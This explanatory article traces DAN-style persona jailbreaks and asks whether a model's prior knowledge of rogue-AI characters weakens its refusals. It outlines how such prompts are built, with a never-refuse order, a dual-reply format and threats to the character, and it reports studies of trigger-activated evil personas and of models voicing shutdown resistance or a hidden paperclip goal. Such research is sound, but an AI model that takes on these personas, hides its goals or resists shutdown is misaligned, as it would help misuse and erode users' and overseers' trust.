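# Rogue-AI characters as jailbreak personas: does a model's prior knowledge of a character weaken its refusals?

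## What a persona jailbreak is, and the "do anything now" prompts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would otherwise decline. Many jailbreaks rely on role play: the user asks the model to write as another character, often an AI without rules, and then asks that character the forbidden question. The best-known examples descend from "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a character that a Reddit user made up for ChatGPT in December 2022. Characters like DAN resemble the rogue machines of films and novels, which are common in the text that language models learn from. It is still disputed whether this resemblance helps the prompts work or whether any character with the same instructions would work as well.

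### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, the first phase of its training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of books, articles, code and forum threads. *The persona selection model*, a short account for general readers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, explains that to continue a dialogue or a novel well, a model has to reproduce how a particular speaker would go on, whether that speaker is a real person, a fictional one or a science-fiction robot. A persona is a character whose voice the model writes in.

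A model straight out of pretraining has no consistent voice, but developers can get a rough chatbot from it by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and an assistant and letting the model write the assistant's lines. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early setup whose input opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful. The model kept the assistant helpful because that was the most likely way for the text to continue.

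Next, in post-training, developers adjust the model on conversations of this kind, reinforcing accurate and helpful replies and suppressing harmful ones. Most of a chatbot's refusals come from this phase. Researchers often report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model gives real help with, is a stricter measure of failure, because a model can avoid refusing and still give a vague or useless answer.

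A post-trained model answers by default as a character called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues theorize that post-training refines this one character and leaves the model able to write many others. They call the theory a useful way of thinking but are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour it explains. In *Circuit Vignette*, a short note on the computations inside a model, Kauvar also treats the Assistant as one of many personas, made the default by post-training, and asks what happens when something overrides that default.

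A persona jailbreak is an attempt at such an override in which the user tries to get a refused request answered by having the model speak as another character. This might work because post-training consists largely of conversations in which the Assistant replies, so the habit of refusing may belong to the Assistant, and a different character may lack it. If the model instead refuses because of the content of the request, changing the speaker should make little difference. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, and their position has moved as developers have trained against role-play jailbreaks.

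### From a Reddit post to a family of prompts

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users immediately began to test its limits. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes an early method in which users cast the chatbot as a "superintelligent AI" that advises a villain. DAN's creator, an engineering student with the Reddit handle walkerspider, told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that r/ChatGPT was full of "evil" versions of the chatbot when he had his idea. He meant DAN to be neutral, an AI that ignored the preset restrictions without particularly favoring bad content. He spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt.

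The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) adds that walkerspider drew on a forum where users were getting the chatbot to imitate a computer terminal or to discuss politics in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". DAN therefore came as much from role play in general as from stories about machines. His post rose to the top of the forum in December, though the exact date and the credit are slightly uncertain. His first published exchange, as Slashdot reproduced it, contains the date 14 December 2022, while Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* dates the first instructional guide to 15 December and credits a different user. The Post and Getahun are better evidence, because both interviewed walkerspider and name him as the originator.

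Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working, and they suspected that OpenAI was blocking it. OpenAI declined to comment to The Washington Post, though its chief technology officer had told the paper in December that the company updated the model weekly. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and published the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Version 5.0, posted on 4 February 2023, added a game in which the character lost points for refusing and would cease to exist at zero. Two more versions followed on 7 February, one of them called SAM, for "Simple DAN".

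By then the results were uneven. When Vice tried a DAN prompt that week, ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but refused two requests, saying both times that it could not comply "even as DAN". One request was for a government secret, which the model could not have supplied anyway, so it was a weak test. The other refusal shows that a model can take on the character's name and still keep the Assistant's limits.

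Sites for trading prompts soon appeared. Fortune (2023) profiled the founder of one, Jailbreak Chat, where visitors uploaded prompts, tried other people's and voted on how well they worked. Voting favoured prompts that succeeded but gave users no reason to find out why. Users kept adding clauses to these prompts, and few had reason to remove one and test the prompt again.

### What the prompts have in common

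The DAN family is the set of prompts descended from the original, and most share four parts. They give the model a different, named AI to speak as. They claim that this AI has no rules, usually with a short story about how it escaped its makers' restrictions. They order the character never to refuse. They also set an output format, often two replies, the first from the Assistant in its usual way and the second from the character under its own label.

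Some versions threaten the character, as DAN 5.0 did. Some tell it to invent an answer when it lacks one, and some give the user a way to return the model to the role if it slips out. Vice also found the same kind of character under the names PACO and "Based".

Two of the four shared parts, the name and the escape story, describe the character. The order and the format specify what the model must do, and a user could attach them to any character or to none. The success of a prompt with all four parts is therefore poor evidence that the character had an effect, and an ordinary user in 2023 had no way to separate the effects of the parts.

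### The 2023 measurements

The largest early study of these prompts is *Do Anything Now* by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, using users' tags and manual checks. They then grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 clusters, which they called "communities". Only eleven clusters contained nine or more prompts.

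The "Basic" cluster holds the original DAN prompt and its close relatives, which tell ChatGPT to become another character and repeat that this character need not follow the rules. The earliest example in the data dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the Reddit post, so the collection doesn't cover the family's first weeks. Prompts in the "Advanced" cluster are longer, averaging 934 tokens (words or fragments of words) compared with 426 for "Basic". They tell ChatGPT that it is running in a special mode without restrictions, rather than asking it to play a separate character like DAN. Other clusters centre on an amoral AI called Anarchy, a character who always contradicts the normal reply, or a fictional world in which the whole exchange takes place.

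For the test, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write thirty questions for each of thirteen kinds of content that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They chose five prompts from each of the eleven large clusters: the earliest, the latest, the one closest to all the others, and two at random. They tried every question with every prompt five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. Another language model, ChatGLM, judged whether each reply answered the question. A reply that only described the topic counted as a failure, so the test comes closer to measuring harmful compliance than to measuring whether the model refused. ChatGLM agreed with human labels on about 90% of a sample of 400.

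The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the thirteen kinds of content.

| Model | Question alone | Average of 55 jailbreak prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |

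The study's best-known result is that five prompts had success rates above 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of them had been online for more than 240 days. Those rates need comparing with the baseline rates in the first column, because the question set included requests for financial advice, legal opinions and campaign material, which the models mostly answered without any jailbreak. GPT-3.5 answered 0.967 of the lobbying questions when asked plainly. The effect is clearer on questions the model did resist, such as those about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5's rate rose from 0.053 to an average of 0.517 with a jailbreak prompt, and to 1.000 with the best one.

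The average prompt was much less effective than the best, raising success on PaLM 2 by under three percentage points. Sometimes a character made the model less likely to comply. GPT-3.5 wrote campaign emails when asked directly, but declined when a prompt had cast it as a character made for sexual role play, replying that such work was not its purpose. The correlation between prompt length and success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant.

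Some of these results bear on whether a character has to be famous. The study also included 129 prompts drawn at random from the small clusters, whose members had barely circulated. These averaged 0.644 on GPT-3.5, against 0.685 for the widely shared prompts, and sixteen of them passed 0.95, so obscure prompts were nearly as effective as popular ones in 2023. A separate named character was not necessary either, since the best "Advanced" prompt, with its special mode, reached about 0.99 on both OpenAI models. However, these results don't isolate the effect of the character, because the prompts differed in name, story, orders, format and length, and the study has no matched comparison, in which two prompts differ only in the feature under study.

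The prompts were much less effective against GPT-3.5 by November 2023. When Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three dated versions of the model, the average success rate for the large clusters was 0.685 in March, 0.671 in June and 0.103 in November. The rate for the plain questions hardly changed (0.410, 0.413 and 0.416), so OpenAI had evidently done something about the prompts and little about the questions. The November version even refused harmless arithmetic when a known jailbreak prompt came with it, and Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. The safeguard seems to have depended on the prompts' wording, since small alterations to the text raised the best prompt's success rate from 0.477 back to 0.857. All these figures are for 2023 systems and are weak evidence of how DAN-type prompts fare on recent models.

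When the prompts were mapped by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, in which people harmlessly ask the model to play a character. A developer who tried to stop persona jailbreaks by forbidding the model to play characters would also block a great deal of innocent use.

### Name, type and description

People who discuss these prompts often say that they call on an "archetype", and the word covers three different things.

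A prompt may name a particular fictional AI, such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or Skynet, the military network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The name itself contains no instructions, so any effect it has must come from what the model learned in training.

A prompt may instead evoke a familiar *type*, such as the rogue AI. In the strict sense, the rogue-AI archetype is an AI character familiar from fiction, journalism or forums that disobeys its makers or has no restrictions. The model can draw on many stories about this type without needing any particular one. Marks and colleagues think the archetype matters even without a jailbreak. They argue that post-training teaches a model that the Assistant is an AI, and that the model then draws on the AIs it has read about, many of which are bad role models.

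Finally, a prompt may include the user's *description* of the character's habits and permissions. A model can follow a description of a character it has never encountered. If the persona was invented for the prompt, the model's only information about the character comes from the prompt.

Experiments can test a character's name, type and description separately. Replacing the name and keeping every other word tests only the name, because an invented AI that has "escaped its restrictions" is still recognisably the rebel machine of the stories. A null result would show that the name has no effect but leave open whether the type matters. To test the type, an experiment needs a character of another kind, perhaps a human criminal, with the same permissions and orders. To test the description, it needs to remove the description and keep only the name.

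DAN's own history covers all three. ChatGPT had no knowledge of events after 2021, as Slashdot noted at the time, so when DAN appeared in December 2022, the model could not have read about him in pretraining. It could, however, have read a great deal of fiction about machines that escape their controls. The first DAN prompt therefore gave a familiar type of character a new name and a description. Human readers also needed DAN explained in familiar terms, and Know Your Meme's *Who (or What) Is ChatGPT Dan?* (2023) introduced him as the Mr. Hyde to ChatGPT's Dr. Jekyll.

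As people wrote about DAN, the name acquired a meaning of its own. Newspapers ran profiles, forums kept numbered versions, and researchers put the phrase "do anything now" in paper titles. Sixth Tone's *How DAN, ChatGPT’s Rogue Twin, Is Wooing Young Chinese* describes a DAN with a low voice, a flirtatious manner and a following on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, where a hashtag for him had nearly 15 million views. That character is quite different from the neutral rule-ignorer that walkerspider had in mind. One of his best-known conversation partners told the magazine that she shapes his personality through detailed prompts, so even a famous DAN depends partly on description.

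A model whose pretraining text runs past early 2023 was very probably trained on mentions of DAN, examples of the prompts and commentary on them. Its developers also know about DAN and can train against it. Because DAN was an invented persona for the first ChatGPT but is a known character for its successors, it is risky to assume that a result from one applies to the other.

### The question

Do characters modelled on familiar rogue or unrestricted AIs get past a model's refusals more often than invented characters described in the same way? If so, is text seen in pretraining the reason?

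One answer is that prior knowledge weakens refusals, because the model has learned from its pretraining text how a rogue AI talks and behaves, and the prompt only has to evoke that character. Another is that the surrounding instructions weaken them, so the claim of having no rules, the order never to refuse and the output format would be just as effective with an unknown character. A third is that using a well-known character makes the model more likely to refuse, because developers have trained their systems against the best-known characters and a familiar name now reveals the jailbreak attempt.

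## The case that a familiar rogue AI works because the model already knows it

If a model already knows the rogue AI from pretraining, a few words giving its name or type might be enough to evoke the character, while an invented persona would need a page of description.

### A repertoire of characters

An early paper, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), explains that the opening text of a conversation describes the character the chatbot plays. The user's messages can extend or override that description, and the character changes accordingly. A user can therefore lead a chatbot, on purpose or by accident, into a part its developers never intended.

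The roles a model plays come from the novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and news in its training text. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a suitable prompt produces a rejected lover. Science fiction often features an AI that attacks humans to protect itself, so a suitable prompt can produce that character too. Shanahan and colleagues cite *2001*, the *Terminator* films and *Ex Machina* as examples, and they worry that real AI systems will imitate the fictional ones.

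They also argue that a model never settles on a single character, and compare this to a game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. Likewise, at any point in a conversation, many characters fit what has been said so far, each with some probability, and every new line makes some of them less likely.

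On this account, a jailbreak raises the probability of a disagreeable character that was available all along. It doesn't expose the model's true self, because the model doesn't have one. But Shanahan and colleagues restrict their argument to models straight out of pretraining and say it is unclear how later training affects it. This seriously limits how far the argument applies here, because most refusals come from that later training.

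Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic extend the argument to post-trained chatbots with their persona selection model. In a strict version they discuss, post-training works like evidence in Bayes' rule. Before post-training, the model spreads probability over many characters who might be writing the assistant's lines. Each training example raises the probability of some characters and lowers that of others. After millions of examples in which the assistant is polite, competent and unwilling to help with crimes, nearly all the probability is on characters of that kind. The rogue AI is still in the model, but it has become very unlikely.

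Marks and colleagues think this strict version goes further than the evidence supports. It still best supports the prior-knowledge view, because it implies that post-training leaves the rogue AI intact and that a prompt can bring it back.

An experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) shows how a name alone could bring out behaviour that a model knows only from descriptions. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of Pangolin speaking. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Answering in German is harmless, though, and no developer had trained the model to avoid it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a name would also overcome a refusal.

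### The argument as a mixture

The view is easier to test once it is written as a formula. Let x be the prompt, r a reply and c a character. Then

P(r | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(r | c, x), summed over all characters c.

The first factor is the probability that character c is speaking, given the prompt, or the character's weight. The second factor is the probability that this character would give this reply. The model's overall chance of giving the reply is the average of this second probability over all the characters it might be playing, with each character counted according to its weight. Nobody has shown that a model contains an explicit list of characters, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on that. The formula describes how the model behaves if the theory is right.

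Suppose there are only two characters, the Assistant and an unrestricted AI, and let r be any reply that gives real help with a harmful request. All the numbers here are invented. The Assistant helps 2% of the time and the unrestricted AI 80% of the time. If the unrestricted AI has weight w, the rate of harmful compliance is

0.02 × (1 − w) + 0.80 × w = 0.02 + 0.78w.

A jailbreak therefore works by raising w. The prompt gives the model two kinds of evidence about who is speaking, the character's name and the character's description. If we treat them as independent, Bayes' rule says that

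odds of the unrestricted AI against the Assistant = starting odds × name factor × description factor.

Suppose post-training leaves starting odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a thin description, perhaps a single clause, doubles those odds, and a full description of the character's history, habits and permissions multiplies them by 2,000. An invented name gives the model no information, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose a name that the model associates with unrestricted AIs multiplies them by 20.

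| Description | Name | Weight of the unrestricted AI | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Invented | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Thin | Known | 28.8% | 24.4% |
| Full | Invented | 95.3% | 76.3% |
| Full | Known | 99.8% | 79.8% |

The known name adds about 21 percentage points when the description is thin and less than 4 when it is full. It multiplies the odds by 20 in both cases, but a full description already puts the probability that the character is speaking near 100%, so the name can add little. If prior knowledge of the character weakens refusals, the gap between known and invented names should be wide for thin descriptions and shrink as the descriptions fill out. If only the instructions matter, there should be no gap at any length.

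But the prediction depends on the starting odds. Suppose a developer has trained hard against role-play jailbreaks and the odds are now 1 to 99,999. With a thin description, harmful compliance is 2.0% for both names. With a full description, it is 3.5% for the invented name and 24.3% for the known one. The name now matters most when the description is full, because the description is no longer enough by itself.

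A name generally helps most when the rest of the prompt leaves the character in doubt. If a name multiplies the odds by k, it adds the most weight when the odds without it are 1/√k. For a factor of 20, that happens when the unrestricted AI already has a weight of about 18%, which the name raises to about 82%. A good experiment would therefore test descriptions of several lengths. With only one length, the model might comply almost always or almost never, and researchers could then find no difference between the names even if the view is correct.

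The example also assumes that a familiar rogue AI is helpful, which is much less obvious. The model's knowledge of a character affects both factors in the formula. HAL 9000's most famous scene shows him refusing a request, and Skynet isn't known for answering questions. A machine that attacks humans to protect itself disobeys its makers, but it wouldn't necessarily help a stranger who wants instructions for a crime. If a prompt gave HAL all the weight and HAL helped with 10% of harmful requests, harmful compliance would be 10%, no matter how convincing the performance was. By contrast, a user can describe an invented persona as willing to help.

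The view is therefore strongest for characters who answer any question in their stories. DAN is the obvious example for models whose pretraining text includes the 2023 coverage of it. The view is weaker for villains from older science fiction, who are far better known but mostly pursue their own plans rather than answer whatever they are asked.

The case also assumes that post-training changed the weights but left the other characters as they were. Marks and colleagues report evidence against this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, without chat formatting, so that the Assistant was not the apparent author. The model changed the subject every time. They also note that post-trained models contain some internal features that pretrained models lack, and that these often relate to refusal, though such features are rare (under 1% of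 the total in one study they cite).

One of their explanations is "persona leakage", in which post-training gives every character the model writes some of the Assistant's traits. In the formula, leakage lowers the chance that the unrestricted AI helps. If that chance fell from 80% to 5%, no name or description could raise harmful compliance above 5%. Anthropic also suggests that longer and more intensive post-training could make future models less persona-like. Marks and colleagues say they saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this was an impression, not a measurement.

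### Tracing a rogue AI's words to their source

Most of the evidence for this view is about where the content of a role comes from. It supports the premise that models draw on stored text about rogue AIs, but leaves open whether this lowers refusals. None of the studies described here compared refusals for a known rogue AI and an invented one given the same description.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for the premise directly. An influence function estimates how much one training passage contributed to one reply. The ideal method would be to add another copy of the passage to the training set, train the model again and see whether the reply became more likely. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of passages, so influence functions approximate the answer:

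influence of passage z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is a measure of how likely the reply is, L is the model's prediction error on the passage, and H is the curvature of the training error around the current parameters. A passage is influential if learning it better would shift the parameters in a way that makes the reply more likely. For a large model, H is too large to invert exactly. The study's technical advance was an approximation efficient enough for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

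Grosse and colleagues applied the method to three replies in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant sounded like a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers don't want. In the first, the assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living. In the second, a user asked for a plan to make many paperclips and suggested thinking like a superintelligent agent, and the assistant's plan included defending the factory against attempts to stop production. In the third, when asked about its goals, the assistant said it wanted to become superintelligent and gather resources.

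The passages that most influenced the largest model's paperclip and superintelligence replies were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a powerful machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. The passages for the shutdown reply were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines, often ones that wanted to survive. The top passage was a scene in which HAL seems lonely and asks why his human crew has to leave. The next was about a man close to death in a desert, so the reply also drew on writing about humans who fear dying.

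The results were very different for a model with 810 million parameters. The training passages that most influenced its replies shared words with them but were unrelated in meaning, and one for the paperclip reply just repeated the word "paper". Only the larger model's replies were linked to stories about rogue AIs. The researchers found no nearly identical sentences in the training text, so the larger model wasn't copying. They concluded that it was imitating a type of character, and considered this weak evidence against the alternative that it had worked out its answers by planning towards a goal.

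The paperclip case fits the mixture argument well because the user briefly described a type of character without naming one, and the stored scenario supplied the rest. But the study's evidence is limited because the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the influence calculations used pretrained models. The search covered only a fraction of the pretraining text, and the method captures small changes around the finished model better than large reorganisations during training. More importantly, none of the three users asked for anything harmful. The early assistant also often added that the role was unrealistic or unethical, so it took on the role's content but kept some of its own judgement.

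Grosse and colleagues also found that passages had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. Reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero. They didn't test character names, but if the result extends to them, text that names a character and then tells what it did should help a prompt containing that name much more than text that leaves the name until the end. Most stories and encyclopedia articles introduce the character first.

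Marks and colleagues asked a more recent model, Claude Opus 4, what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, with a phrase about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. This model too wrote that its goal was making paperclips. It reasoned about how to hide the goal, then gave the user an ordinary answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal. It very likely came from stories about AI takeover.

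This is a single example, and the researchers had already supplied the idea of a secret goal. The model added the paperclips. The borrowed character changed the model's private reasoning but not the answer the user received, which was harmless.

### Changing what a model reads

Influence functions only estimate what would happen if the training text were different. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text and trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and about 50 billion more in a final stage with higher-quality material. Only the text related to AI differed between the models.

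One model was trained on the ordinary mix of text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the main pretraining text, which they replaced with other documents from the same collection. The remaining two models were trained on the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents, which made up roughly 1% of the total. In one set of documents, AIs in high-stakes situations chose harmful actions, and in the other they chose good ones. The documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

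To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenario questions from writing and podcasts about AI safety. Each told the model being tested that it was an AI in some situation and offered it two actions. One was aligned, meaning what its developers would want, and the other was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions from articles. The researchers held out the other 1,503, from textbooks, to see whether the effect would generalise.

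| AI-related text in pretraining | Score on article questions | Score on textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary mix plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary mix plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI affected how these models expected an AI to behave. Removing it lowered the scores, and adding stories about good AIs lowered them much further, even on questions the stories didn't cover. This is the best causal evidence that pretraining text shapes the AI characters in a model.

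Adding about five and a half billion tokens about misbehaving AIs had a much smaller effect, raising the score by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% it would score by choosing at random between two options, so it isn't evidence of a strong tendency to act like a villain. Ordinary web text may already contain so much about rogue AIs that adding more changes little, but the study can't confirm this.

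Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Both sets included safety examples. The effects of pretraining shrank but persisted. When both were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs scored 9% and the ordinary one scored 34%.

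The model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs had a lower misalignment score than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. This result fits poorly with the simplest form of the prior-knowledge view, in which more text about rogue AIs should make rogue behaviour easier to bring out. The result depended on timing, though, because some versions that received the documents later in training stayed more misaligned after post-training.

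These were one-turn, multiple-choice tests of small models, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per condition. The questions also covered only what an AI does by default. They didn't test whether a user can replace the default character with another, as a persona jailbreak tries to do. The researchers released their models, so someone could test this directly by giving the same persona jailbreaks to the ordinary model and to the one trained on almost no text about rogue AIs. If prior knowledge weakens refusals, prompts built on HAL or a similar character should work better on the ordinary model, while prompts with invented, fully described characters should work about equally well on both.

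### Giving a model a character

Some of the evidence comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues summarise a study in which Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Wang's team used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had the strongest control over emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this feature and better when they suppressed it. In pretraining documents, the same feature responded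 to quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of villain that the model had already learned.

Prompts appear to work through the same mechanism as fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues (2025) found internal directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and a model shifts along them both when a prompt asks for the trait and when training instils it. Work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that tracks how close the current character is to the Assistant, is consistent with this. So it is plausible that a jailbreak prompt and a bad fine-tuning set reach the same stored characters. But the toxic persona covers many unpleasant speakers, so it is evidence that familiar types of character have an effect and doesn't show whether a famous name adds anything.

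An experiment with a real historical villain bears more directly on familiarity. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions included the same unusual formatting instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a question included this instruction, the fine-tuned model said its name was Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of open-ended questions, but that it behaved normally without the instruction.

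The model needed only a few biographical facts to identify the man and fill in some of the rest, which is the clearest example of what familiarity contributes. It couldn't have done this with an invented character, because it would have had no prior knowledge to draw on.

It also shows that a model can take a character's name without usually behaving like the character. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, which told the model to adopt unexpected characters in role play. When they used this instruction and the format again at test time, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, but only 13% of their answers to the open-ended questions were misaligned. Similarly, ChatGPT agreed to be DAN and then refused as DAN. In the terms of the formula, a model can give a character nearly all the weight,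 at least judging by the name it uses, and still rarely do what the character is notorious for. The open-ended questions were not harmful requests, so the 13% isn't a rate of harmful compliance.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, measured harmful compliance in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned the models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The training data was everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance, with answers GPT-5 wrote in the chosen character. They then tested the models with 100 malicious requests, using prompts that matched the trait. A reply counted as a success only if another language model judged that it gave the user something harmful and usable.

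| Model | Trait | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Evil | 1% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic | 0% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Making things up | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Evil | 0% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophantic | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Making things up | 0% | 81% |

They also trained versions that showed the bad character only after a trigger, such as a rare word at the start of the message. With the trigger, matching prompts succeeded between 44% and 95% of the time. Without it, the models refused at least 92% of harmful requests. A model that appears safe can therefore contain a character that emerges only after the right cue, and on the prior-knowledge view a famous name is such a cue.

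Successful prompts shifted the models' internal activity strongly along the "evil" direction, while failed direct requests did not. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They propose that fine-tuning gave the models a lasting character, which the prompts then activated. In the mixture formula, this would mean that fine-tuning raised the starting odds of the bad character.

But the training could also have weakened refusals more directly, because the evil models learned from thousands of examples in which the assistant gave harmful answers. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained on equally bad advice without a consistent character, which the table doesn't include. The traits were also general and weren't tied to a famous character.

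The results from before fine-tuning may matter most for persona jailbreaks. Llama's and Qwen's pretraining data surely included many evil characters, and the prompts matched the evil trait closely enough to work on most requests after fine-tuning. On the original models, the same prompts succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. For these two models and these prompts, knowledge of villains from pretraining was not enough to overcome the refusals learned in post-training.

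## The case that the instructions do the work and the character is incidental

If a jailbreak gets past refusals because of its scene, orders and required answer format, it should work almost as well with an unknown character in place of a famous rogue AI, or with no character at all.

### Competing objectives

The best-known theory of this kind is "competing objectives", from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing means breaking an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

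One of their test prompts told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions like this one, so the model tends to comply. Refusals rarely follow such openings in the text it learned from, so the model is then most likely to continue with an answer. Another prompt told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals.

Wei and colleagues tested both explanations by changing the instruction and keeping the rest of the prompt. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly. It answered 22% with the agreeable opening and 6% with a neutral greeting instead. It answered 25% with the ban on refusal language and none when the researchers reversed the rules. The sample is small (22% is seven requests). Wei and colleagues also counted any on-topic answer as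 a success, whatever its quality, so the rates are closer to non-refusal than to harmful compliance.

Wei and colleagues explain DAN in the same way. His many instructions exploit the model's training to obey, and the label that opens his replies acts like the agreeable opening. If that is right, any other name in the same position should work about as well. However, the explanation also relies on pretraining, because a label affects the reply through the kind of text the model predicts will follow it. A model trained on a lot of text about DAN may predict something different after his name than after an invented one. Prior knowledge of the character could therefore still matter, and Wei and colleagues didn't test DAN with his name changed.

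Other results from Wei and colleagues show that a jailbreak doesn't need a character. The most effective prompt on GPT-4 assigned no character and succeeded on 94% of the original 32 requests, compared with 75% for the best role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat. On 317 further requests, the rates were 93% and 86%. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the same characterless prompt succeeded on 81% of the original requests and the role-play prompt on none. But because the characterless prompt also encoded the request, its success isn't evidence that instructions alone are enough. Encoding exploits a different weakness, which they call mismatched generalization, meaning that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does.

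A prompt that cast the model as an evil confidant gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-4 refused all 32 requests when the researchers sent the prompt as an ordinary message, but answered 53% when they used it as the system prompt. The character was the same in both tests, and only the position of the text changed, along with the authority the model gave to the instructions.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls competing objectives, together with mismatched generalization, a prominent hypothesis for why safeguards fail, but adds that the specific reasons remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. Testing that idea for role play means trying each part of a prompt with and without the others.

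### Taking role-play prompts apart

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four "wrappers", all the text that surrounds a harmful request, and divided each into three parts. The persona part gives the model's identity and assignment. The scenario part places the request in a scene. The closing instructions give the task, the rules and the answer format. They tested all eight combinations of including or omitting each part, keeping the wording and order of the remaining text the same.

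The study used 257 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, two public collections for safety testing. Each request was paired with a benign twin written with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output but without the harmful aim. The twins show whether a wrapper also affects answers to harmless requests, and they allow a comparison of the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless versions of the same question.

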